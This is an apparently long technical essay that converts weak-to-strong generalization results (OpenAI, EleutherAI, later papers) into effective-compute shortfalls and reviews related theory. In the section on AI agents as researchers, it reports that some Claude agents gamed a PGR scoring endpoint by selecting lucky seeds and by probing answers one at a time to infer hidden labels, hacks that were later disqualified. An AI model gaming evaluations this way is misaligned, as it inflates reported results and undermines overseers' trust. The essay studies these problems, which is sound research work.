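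OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-3.5. If its compute was halfway between GPT-3's and GPT-4's on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 used about 8 times as much compute as GPT-3.5. A student that performs close to GPT-3.5 would then have a shortfall of about 8x, and one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have a shortfall of 8x to 67x.

These ratios are probably too low, because they are in raw rather than effective compute. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on less text than would have been best for a model of its size. A member of the GPT-4 family with the same raw compute as GPT-3 should outperform it, so the member that equals GPT-3 must have less than 1/67 of GPT-4's compute. As an illustration, if better methods were worth a factor of five, the 8x would become 40x and the 67x would become about 335x. The 3.5-level member of the family may then have about 1/40 of GPT-4's compute.

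The estimates suggest a shortfall of roughly 10x to 300x for the headline result, or 1 to 2.5 OOMs. The low end requires using either raw compute or the larger of the two possible GPT-2-level supervisors. The high end requires a curve that flattens considerably or a student nearer to GPT-3 than to GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's summary, Burns and colleagues place the student between those two models, which allows for the second possibility. Rounding adds some uncertainty, since a PGR of 75% instead of 80% would raise the straight-line estimate from 25x to 56x.

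All of this applies to a typical language task with a very wide gap between supervisor and student. In an appendix on their plans for aligning future models, Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision might only have to bridge a narrower gap of 4 OOMs of effective compute. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* similarly targets superhuman models less than roughly 4 OOMs of effective pretraining compute beyond human level.

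A narrower gap does not guarantee a smaller shortfall, because the confidence loss helps most when the gap is wide. EleutherAI placed its own two models, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the plot and noted that the loss seems to make little difference there. By its assumptions, the two are about 2.4 OOMs apart. If a student recovered only half of a 4-OOM gap, the shortfall on a straight curve would be 2 OOMs, or 100x, compared with 25x for a 7-OOM gap with a PGR of 80%.

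The shortfall also measures only the student's answers, and the student's internal activations may contain information that its answers don't show. The team tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original models, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. When the team fine-tuned the models on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably higher than the weakly supervised students' own accuracy. Weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even where its output was wrong. The probe can't be trained without correct labels, but its accuracy suggests that some of the lost compute is recoverable.

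Prompting gives another reason to think that the ability to do these tasks is easy to elicit from a large model. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Prompting did worse when the examples had weak labels, but for the largest students it still matched or beat naive fine-tuning. The confidence loss generally did better than prompting with weak labels.

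### Reward models

The shortfalls for reward modelling are much larger. Naive fine-tuning recovers about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student are fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

Generative fine-tuning, a different method, helped somewhat. The team first trained the student to continue the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This is meant to make the relevant features of the conversations more prominent in the model before it sees any weak labels. The method raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling models had the same extra training. PGR reached 30% to 40% when the team also stopped training at the point where the student scored best against the correct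 answers.

To put these figures on the compute scale, take a supervisor at one ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and a student at a hundredth, which is about where the plots for generative fine-tuning end. The gap is then 5 OOMs. A straight curve gives these shortfalls:

| Method | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10% | 4.5 OOMs (32,000x) |
| With generative fine-tuning | 20–30% | 3.5–4 OOMs (3,200–10,000x) |
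| With generative fine-tuning and ideal stopping | 30–40% | 3–3.5 OOMs (1,000–3,200x) |

The last row is not achievable in practice, because a developer who had the correct answers would not need weak labels. The row above it gives the realistic figure, which is still one or two OOMs worse than the headline result on language tasks.

The differences in accuracy are small, though. The accuracy axis in the plot of naive results runs only from 60% to 72%, so 7 OOMs of compute with correct labels add at most 12 points. Each point therefore corresponds to at least 0.6 OOM on average, or nearly 4x. A student that recovers only a tenth of the gap is at most 11 points below its ceiling. Extra compute adds little accuracy on this task, probably because people often disagree about which of two replies is better, and this partly explains a compute shortfall of several thousand times.

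These grounds still don't justify dismissing the result. An assistant trained against a reward model inherits its errors, and a few points of accuracy may matter a lot once training starts to exploit those errors. Burns and colleagues did not test this. In the first version of their paper, they concluded from the reward-modelling results that naive reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They softened this to "may scale poorly" in the conference version.

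### Chess

On language tasks, larger students are more accurate than smaller ones, even with the same weak supervisor. But on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, accuracy barely rises with student size, so GPT-4 does about as well as a far smaller student and not much better than its supervisor.

On a flat curve, the student's score stays the same as its compute grows tenfold, so its equivalent compute also stays the same and its shortfall grows tenfold. With a PGR near zero, the equivalent model is the supervisor itself, so for GPT-4 and a supervisor with one ten-millionth of its compute, the shortfall approaches the whole gap of 7 OOMs. Burns and colleagues suggest that the curves may turn downwards for the largest students, in which case extra compute would lower the student's score.

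Some of this loss was avoidable. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included chess games, so the models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Students fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models before fine-tuning. A developer in that position would do better to discard the weak labels, use the original model, and report that model's shortfall.

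Stronger supervisors raise PGR, which can exceed 40% when the supervisor is only a little smaller than the student. This led the team to try bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still. The team used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off.

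An invented example shows how much compute a chain of intermediate models could save. Suppose the final student is 6 OOMs above the original supervisor, the intermediate models are at 2 and 4 OOMs, and accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each student recovers 40% of the distance between its immediate supervisor's score and its own ceiling, the first performs like a correctly supervised model at 0.8 OOMs. The second reaches 0.8 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 2.08 OOMs, and the third reaches 2.08 + 0.4 × 3.92 = 3.65 OOMs. The final shortfall is 2.35 OOMs, or about 225x. If the final student learned directly from the original supervisor and recovered only 5% of the gap, the shortfall would be 5.7 OOMs, or about 500,000x.

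The example somewhat favors bootstrapping. Each student falls short of its ceiling, so the distance to the next ceiling grows from 2 OOMs to 3.2 and then 3.92, and on chess a wider distance means a lower PGR. Using more, smaller steps would help. If each intermediate model is pretrained with a tenth of the compute of the next one, all of them together add about 11% to the compute needed to pretrain the final model, and a developer may already have them.

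Bootstrapping seems to work where PGR falls as the gap widens, because several short steps then outperform one long step. On the language tasks and reward modelling, PGR stayed about the same or rose with the gap. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Performance on chess puzzles can also suffer even when every label is correct. People usually supervise easy cases better than hard ones, so the team fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. These models did better overall on the test puzzles than models without fine-tuning, but about the same or slightly worse on the hard ones. Converting average accuracy to effective compute would show a modest shortfall and hide the lack of improvement on hard puzzles.

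### A match between two image models

The paper's clearest conversion doesn't require a curve. It comes from an experiment in which AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, supervised two students, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, in identifying what a photograph shows. Both students had already learned from unlabeled images through a method called DINO. The team left their weights unchanged, trained only a linear probe on top of each with 40,000 images, and tested on another 10,000.

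AlexNet scored 56.6%. The students scored as follows:

| Student | With correct labels | With AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

Trained on AlexNet's labels, ViT-B/8 scores 64.2%, which is 10.7 points below its score with correct labels and half a point above ResNet-50's score with correct labels. Each score has a standard error of about half a point on the 10,000 test images, so the weakly supervised ViT-B/8 is effectively equivalent to a correctly supervised ResNet-50.

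PGR alone is misleading for comparing the two students. ResNet-50 has the higher PGR, but ViT-B/8 is 3.5 points more accurate with the same supervisor. Its PGR is lower only because its ceiling is so much higher. However, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 adds 11.2 points with correct labels and only 3.5 with AlexNet's labels, about 31% as much. If gains from further improvements shrank by the same proportion, matching the original ceiling would take a far better model than ViT-B/8.

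This result gives an equivalent model but not a reliable compute factor, because the paper doesn't report training compute for either student and the two differ in architecture as well as size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/8 is a transformer, so part of the difference between their ceilings may come from architecture. If the transformer is more efficient, a transformer that scores 64% with correct labels would need less compute than ResNet-50, and the true shortfall would be larger than the ratio of the two models' training compute.

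## Later experiments and whether better methods shrink the shortfall

Since 2023, researchers have repeated OpenAI's experiment with open models. They usually report PGR, and few train enough models on correct labels to draw a ground-truth curve. EleutherAI came closest to an effective-compute conversion when it marked its two models on OpenAI's compute axis, but it did not name an equivalent model. Later studies also report only accuracy or PGR.

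Most of these experiments pair a small model with a slightly larger one, which limits what a high PGR can show. A student with eight times its supervisor's compute has a shortfall of only 8x even if it learns nothing beyond what the supervisor knows. In OpenAI's best result, GPT-4 recovered 80% of its gap, but its shortfall on a straight curve was still about 25x. A method that succeeds across a small gap therefore removes a smaller shortfall than the one GPT-4 still had.

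### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used a small model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. It trained them on 25 datasets, including the 22 from OpenAI's experiment, and set four aside because all of its models scored almost perfectly on them. On the other 21, the student consistently had a higher ROC AUC than its supervisor. ROC AUC is the chance that a model rates a random true statement above a random false one.

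The confidence loss beat naive fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). Two other changes to the loss did no better. One penalised uncertain predictions, and the other trained the student only on questions where its predictions were uncertain. EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, but this gave no consistent gain. Simple classifiers trained on the student's activations did worse than ordinary training, whether EleutherAI used them to answer the test questions, to replace the weak labels or to remove the labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions.

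EleutherAI concluded that naive fine-tuning might already draw out nearly all of the student model's knowledge about these tasks, but added that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

EleutherAI's results can't be converted into effective compute because it has correct-label scores for only two models, which come from different families. By its own rough assumptions, the two are about 2.4 orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, so a student that scores between them could have a shortfall of anywhere from 1x to 250x.

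### Weaker supervisors and larger students

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied the gap between supervisor and student on OpenAI's image task. They retrained AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps to get better and worse supervisors for the vision transformer. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

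With a weaker supervisor, the student therefore starts lower and recovers a smaller share of the distance, so its equivalent compute must also fall. Liu and Alahi's results don't show by how much, because their supervisors have nearly the same compute and differ in how long the last layer was trained.

Language models show a similar pattern in at least one study. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a student with 7 billion parameters gained much more in alignment from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion. Larger students also gained more from weak supervision. These gains are measured against the starting model, not as a share of a performance gap, so the shortfall can't be calculated from them.

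The effect can also depend on what researchers measure. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) is about distillation during pretraining, where a student learns partly from another model's predictions of the next word. Each teacher and student trained on 50 billion tokens, and only their sizes differed. Smaller teachers still helped larger students on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of text. But every smaller teacher made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text like its training data. Converting these results to effective compute would therefore show a gain if based on downstream accuracy but a shortfall if based on loss on familiar text.

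The student's pretraining also matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints beat their supervisors, and the shift was fairly abrupt. It coincided with the models starting to represent concepts as simple directions in their activations.

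If the curve for weakly supervised students has a jump in it, a slope measured on one side is a poor guide to the other side. Checkpoints would suit a proper conversion because there are many of them and the pretraining compute of each is known, but a researcher would have to fine-tune each one on correct labels as well. Yao and colleagues count a student as successful when it beats its supervisor, which shows only that the shortfall is smaller than the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels.

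### One student with two supervisors

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, provides the best data for a conversion. They trained Qwen-14B on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, the second of which is from the same family as Qwen-14B. They also published all three models' scores when trained on correct labels.

Their method uses weak labels only where they seem necessary. A classifier estimates the probability that the student can already answer a question correctly. If that probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, which the team adjusts slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

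Training the classifier still requires correct labels. The team trained it on ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and then applied it to other tasks. It worked well on science questions (SciQ), with an AUC of 89%, and moderately on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading comprehension (CosmosQA), with about 80% on each. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its AUC was 48%, no better than guessing. A developer would need correct labels for a reasonably similar task, and these may be hard to find for tasks people can't judge.

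These are the accuracies with the selective method, with PGR in brackets:

| Task | GPT-2, correct labels | Qwen-1.8B, correct labels | Qwen-14B, GPT-2's labels | Qwen-14B, Qwen-1.8B's labels | Qwen-14B, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 83.8% | 83.3% (65%) | 90.6% (71%) | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 78.9% | 68.6% (15%) | 83.4% (41%) | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 79.1% | 75.1% (35%) | 83.9% (45%) | 89.7% |

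With GPT-2 as its supervisor, Qwen-14B scores below the correctly supervised Qwen-1.8B on all three tasks, although the difference on SciQ is half a point and may be noise. Qwen-14B has 7.8 times as many parameters, so if it also saw at least as much text in pretraining, its shortfall is about 8x or more on every task. How much more is unclear, because the team tested no smaller Qwen model, and GPT-2 belongs to a different family and generation.

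The SciQ results show that PGR is a poor guide to compute. The student recovers 65% of the gap with one supervisor and 71% with the other, but its shortfall is about 8x with GPT-2's labels and only 1.8x with Qwen-1.8B's. The 1.8x figure comes from linear interpolation between the two Qwen models.

The same table shows whether PGR from a small gap predicts the result across a large one. If the student had recovered the same share of the gap with GPT-2's labels as it did with Qwen-1.8B's, it would have scored 85.0% on SciQ, 75.1% on BoolQ and 77.2% on CosmosQA. Its actual scores were 1.7, 6.4 and 2.1 points lower. The predicted SciQ score is also above that of the correctly supervised Qwen-1.8B, while the actual score is just below it.

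Three tasks and two supervisors are not much evidence, and Burns and colleagues found that PGR held up well across wide gaps on language tasks, but the errors here all go in the same direction.

With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, switching from naive fine-tuning to the selective method shrinks the shortfall from 3.1x to 1.8x on SciQ, from 5.4x to 3.4x on BoolQ and from 5.0x to 3.1x on CosmosQA. Each reduction is a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 in compute. These figures assume that the two Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text. If the amount grew in proportion to model size, as EleutherAI assumed for the GPT-4 family, the models are 60x apart in compute and the shortfalls under the selective method are 3.3x, 11x and 9.7x, respectively.

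PGR is also noisier when the gap is small. The gap between Qwen-1.8B and the ceiling is 10 to 11 points on each task, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by 9 or 10 percentage points. With GPT-2 as supervisor, one point changes it by about 4. Two methods whose PGRs differ by ten percentage points across a small gap may differ by only a few correct answers on the test.

### Other changes to the loss

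In a comparison of the selective method with several losses from earlier work, the confidence loss beat naive fine-tuning in four of the six combinations of task and supervisor. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, the student trained with this loss scored 62.2%, below GPT-2 itself. A loss based on reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's, did less well on SciQ but beat naive fine-tuning in all six combinations.

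Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found consistent improvements from a close relative, reverse cross-entropy. Write w for the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes and p for the student's. The reverse penalty swaps the roles of the two in ordinary cross-entropy:

$$-\,p \log w - (1-p)\log(1-w)$$

If the supervisor gives both answers equal probability, w is 0.5 and the penalty is the same whatever the student predicts, so the label has no influence. If w is 0.9, the penalty falls steadily as p rises to 1. Ordinary cross-entropy would instead pull the student towards 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, training it to copy the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its answers. Like the confidence loss, the reverse penalty makes the student's predictions more confident, but its target doesn't depend on those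 predictions, so it can't help much on questions where the supervisor gives a wrong answer high probability.

### Choosing supervisors by their mistakes

A developer may have several weak supervisors rather than one, such as experts in different fields. Liu and Alahi propose starting with a general supervisor and then bringing in specialists. Each image gets its label from the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction. They then drop labels that still look unreliable because the student and the teacher disagree. On OpenAI's image task, this method beat a single teacher by more than 15%.

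Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that the most accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice, because a student picks up only the supervisor errors it can represent. A supervisor with large errors that the student can't learn may be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student copies in full.

In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

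A developer can't find out which situation applies by looking at the supervisors' answers, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' answers to every question are the same in both cases, and so are the answers of the students trained on them. In one case, the student does worse than the first supervisor and better than the second, while in the other it does better than the first and worse than the second. The best way to weight the supervisors also differs between the two cases.

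A few correct labels can be enough to choose among the supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how different their students turn out, and it does not grow with the size of the student's internal representation. This is encouraging if people can still check a few answers, even at great expense.

Li and Cai's proofs apply to simple students that respond linearly to their labels. Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear in this way, so the proofs don't give a PGR or an equivalent model for a language model. They do show that two supervisors with the same accuracy and the same ceiling can produce students with very different shortfalls, which is another reason not to apply one supervisor's PGR to another.

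### Advice instead of labels

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the weak supervisor an easier task. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model doesn't need to know the correct answer, and its comment may be only that a condition is missing or that the reasoning skips a step.

The first experiments involved no training. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised the output of Phi-4, which has 14 billion. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the share of correct first attempts rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With help from Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B's score on 60 competition maths problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is only two more problems solved.

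Some of this improvement probably comes from having a second try rather than from the advice. Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model a deliberately bad critique, one that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Over 16 attempts on IFEval, the strong model got at least one right answer for 77.8% of the questions on its own, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the bad one, so most of the gain remained even with bad advice. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%. The bad critique produced no gain there, which suggests that the content of the critique mattered.

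The revisions also take compute, since the strong model writes two answers for each attempt. Eight attempts with a critic use about as many strong-model answers as 16 without one. In that comparison, the critic method still scores higher on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%), but slightly lower on the maths problems (85.0% against 86.7%).

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique. Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, started at 38.2% on 121 science questions and peaked at 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Choosing when to stop training would require correct answers to check against.

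The team also uses correct answers to select critiques for training, keeping a critique only if the revised answer is correct. This check would not be available for tasks beyond the supervisor's ability. The team did not train a set of correctly supervised models at different sizes or report PGR, so the results show that critiques help but not how large a shortfall remains.

### Training without a supervisor

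Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, drop the weak supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the strong model label the training data itself. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked as correct. The weight α sets the balance between them. Labels that follow a single concept the model has learned, such as truth, should predict each other well.

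Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks another example, asks the model for the most likely label given the ones it already has, and repairs any contradictions. If the total score goes up, it keeps the new label. If the score goes down, it sometimes keeps the label anyway to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. Finally, the team fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

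The results are very close to the ceiling:

| Task | Model | With correct labels | With ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | Llama 8B | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama 70B | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing an author's gender from a blog post | Llama 70B | 80.5% | 79.7% |

There is no supervisor here, and so no PGR in the usual sense, but there is still a loss of about one point on each task. If going from Llama 8B to Llama 70B added ten points on TruthfulQA with correct labels, the loss of 1.1 points would correspond to a compute shortfall of about 1.3x. If it added only three points, the shortfall would be 2.2x. Both shortfalls are small, and the differences from the ceiling are close to the variation between training runs.

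On the gender task, people got about 60% right. If we treat them as the supervisor, ICM recovers 96% of the gap between their accuracy and the ceiling without using any of their labels. The estimate of human accuracy is rough because it comes from only five annotators and 100 test examples.

ICM also did better with scale on TruthfulQA, where it fell moderately short of correct labels with Llama 8B and roughly matched them with Llama 70B. Two model sizes on one task can't establish a trend, but if this pattern continued, the shortfall would shrink as models grow, the opposite of what OpenAI saw on chess.

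Another test supports Li and Cai's argument that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters about labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. The model always did better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where the labels are wrong.

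ICM fails completely when the model has no reason to use the concept that people have in mind. The team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the unlabeled poems indicates that the sun matters, so a more capable model could not infer it either. Weak labels have an advantage here because even a poor supervisor with this preference conveys some information about it.

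The team also tried the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They trained one reward model on labels from a version of ICM and another on Anthropic's usual human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. This suggests that the method isn't limited to simple tests. However, the comparison is with human labels rather than correct ones, so it doesn't show how far either assistant is from its ceiling.

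### AI agents as researchers

The highest PGR in this literature comes from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two researchers spend seven days tuning four known methods on a chat task, in which the model predicts which of two replies people prefer. With Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the researchers reached a PGR of 23% at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 97%.

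The student has eight times as many parameters as its supervisor and is from a newer generation, so the gap in effective compute is more than eightfold by an unknown amount. If the gap is 100x and the curve is straight, the researchers' best method leaves a shortfall of about 35x and the agents' best method leaves 1.15x. The experiment gives no evidence that the agents' PGR would hold across OpenAI's gap of 7 OOMs, but if it did, the shortfall would be 1.6x, compared with 25x for the confidence loss. The team also published no scores for correctly supervised models between the two sizes, so even the equivalent model for the chat task is unknown.

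The 97% probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. Some agents trained many copies with different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether PGR rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these hacks.

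Performance on new tasks is a better guide. Anthropic applied the agents' two best methods to checking maths and code. The best recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, and the code result was still about double that of the human-tuned methods. The runner-up recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code. With the same assumed compute gap of 100x, the best method's shortfall would be 1.3x on maths and about 11x on code.

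The team also tried one of the methods, which had a PGR of 78% on the chat task, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. This method corrects the weak labels before training. It prompts the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several phrasings and showing the replies in both orders, and estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question. It then combines the student's answers with the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule. The student is then trained on the corrected labels, and its new predictions are used to correct the labels again.

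Suppose the untrained student assigns an 80% probability to reply A being better, the supervisor labels B as better, and the supervisor is right on 60% of such questions. The combined weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so the corrected label changes from B to A, with a probability of 73%. If the student assigns A only 52%, the weights are 0.21 and 0.29, and the label remains B.

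On Sonnet 4, the method raised accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the case of 52%. They suspect their prompt was too simple, since it only had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. This is plausible, because ICM got useful preferences from the same model by showing it many examples at once.

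Anthropic's announcement calls the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one that reached 78%. So the method that reached 97% seems not to have been tested on a larger model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues warn that ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones, and that the reverse can happen. Several approaches that rely on reasoning from examples or on reinforcement learning mostly failed with their small student but might work with a more capable one.

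## What theory says about how the shortfall changes with scale

Each shortfall so far is for a student of one size. GPT-4's was roughly 10x to 300x on language tasks, but a developer planning a model with 1,000 times as much compute needs to know whether that factor would stay the same or grow with the model. Almost no experiments cover enough sizes to answer this, so this section relies on a short calculation that shows what to look for and a set of theorems about models far simpler than GPT-4.

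### Two power laws

A neural network's error often falls as a power of its training compute, $C$. Suppose the error is $KC^{-b}$ with correct labels and $K'C^{-b'}$ with weak ones. $K$ and $K'$ set how high each curve starts, and the exponents $b$ and $b'$ set how fast it falls. Ten times more compute cuts the error by about 21% if the exponent is 0.1 and by about 68% if it is 0.5.

Setting a correctly supervised model's error equal to the student's gives the equivalent compute:

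$$K\,C_{eq}^{-b} = K'\,C^{-b'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_{eq} = \left(\frac{K}{K'}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,b'/b}$$

Dividing C by this gives the shortfall:

$$\text{shortfall} = \left(\frac{K'}{K}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the shortfall is the same at every scale. Its size depends heavily on b. A student with 10% more error than its ceiling (for example, 11% instead of 10%) has a shortfall of 2.6x if b is 0.1 and 1.2x if b is 0.5. With twice the ceiling's error, the shortfall is about 1,000x if b is 0.1 and 4x if b is 0.5.

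If b′ is smaller than b, the shortfall grows as the model gets larger. The ratio b′/b is the fraction of each added order of magnitude of compute that the student gains in equivalent compute. If b is 0.1 and b′ is 0.08, the ratio is 0.8, so the student loses a fifth of every order of magnitude the developer adds.

In the worst case, the student's error never falls below some floor, however large the student is. Every further order of magnitude of compute then adds a full order of magnitude to the shortfall, as with the flat chess curves in OpenAI's experiment.

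The table uses b = 0.1 and shows three invented students, which all start at 22% error when a correctly supervised model has 20%. The first has the same exponent as the ceiling, the second has an exponent of 0.08, and the third matches the first until its error reaches a floor of 10%. Shortfalls are in brackets.

| Compute | Correct labels | Same exponent | Smaller exponent | Floor at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
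| 1x | 20% | 22% (2.6x) | 22% (2.6x) | 22% (2.6x) |
| 100x | 12.6% | 13.9% (2.6x) | 15.2% (6.5x) | 13.9% (2.6x) |
| 10,000x | 8.0% | 8.8% (2.6x) | 10.5% (16x) | 10% (9.8x) |
| 1,000,000x | 5.0% | 5.5% (2.6x) | 7.3% (41x) | 10% (980x) |

A researcher who stopped at 100x would find no difference between the first student and the third. Catch-up compute diverges even faster, because under these power laws it equals the shortfall raised to the power b/b′. The second student's 41x therefore becomes about 100x, and the third student can never catch up with a ceiling below 10%.

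The power law applies only to error that a better model could remove. A researcher would first have to subtract the remaining error from both curves. In reward modelling, this includes error that comes from people disagreeing with each other.

If the supervisor is fixed, a constant PGR implies a floor on the student's error. Suppose a supervisor with 40% error trains larger and larger students, and each recovers 80% of the gap. As the ceiling's error approaches zero, the student's error approaches a fifth of 40%, or 8%. For the shortfall to stay constant, PGR has to keep rising. A student with 1.1 times its ceiling's error has a PGR of 0.9 when the ceiling's error is 20% and nearly 0.99 when it is 5%. Burns and colleagues found that PGR on language tasks stayed about level or rose as the gap widened, but a level PGR is compatible with a shortfall that grows without limit.

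### Why a student can beat its supervisor

The theorems don't fit this question well. Most of them compare the student with its supervisor, whereas the shortfall compares it with a correctly supervised model. A student can comfortably beat its supervisor even when a correctly supervised model could match the student with less than half the compute. The theorems also tend to measure scale in training examples or in width (the number of units in a network's layer) rather than in compute. Some of them can still be converted with a little extra work.

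The basic result on why students improve at all comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They study tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct answer. Their theorem states that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the error that remains between the trained student and the weak labels.

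The proof treats each possible set of answers to all the questions as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, because fine-tuning adjusts only its last layer. The supervisor's answers usually lie outside this region, and training moves the student to the point in the region closest to them. The proof assumes that the correct answers lie inside the region and that the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct answers then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answers is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

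If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the theorem guarantees that the student's error is at most 0.18. The supervisor is on the ground-truth curve, so we can convert this bound to effective compute. With b at 0.1, cutting the error from 0.30 to 0.18 takes about 165 times as much compute, so the student's effective compute is at least 165 times its supervisor's. With b at 0.5, it is at least 2.8 times its supervisor's. If the student was trained with 7 OOMs more compute than its supervisor, even the larger gain allows a shortfall of up to 60,000x.

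Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the correct answers and that see a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss used in OpenAI's language experiments.

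The geometry gives one reason to expect weak supervision to work less well at scale. The misfit is the supervisor errors that the student can't reproduce. A more flexible student can fit the weak labels more closely, and if it can fit them exactly, the misfit is zero and the student just reproduces its supervisor. Extra pretraining might have the opposite effect by giving the student a better representation of the task, in which the supervisor's errors are hard to express. The theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger as models grow. Size may not be the right measure of strength either, since in the team's experiments with few samples, a less expressive model learned the better representation and was the better student.

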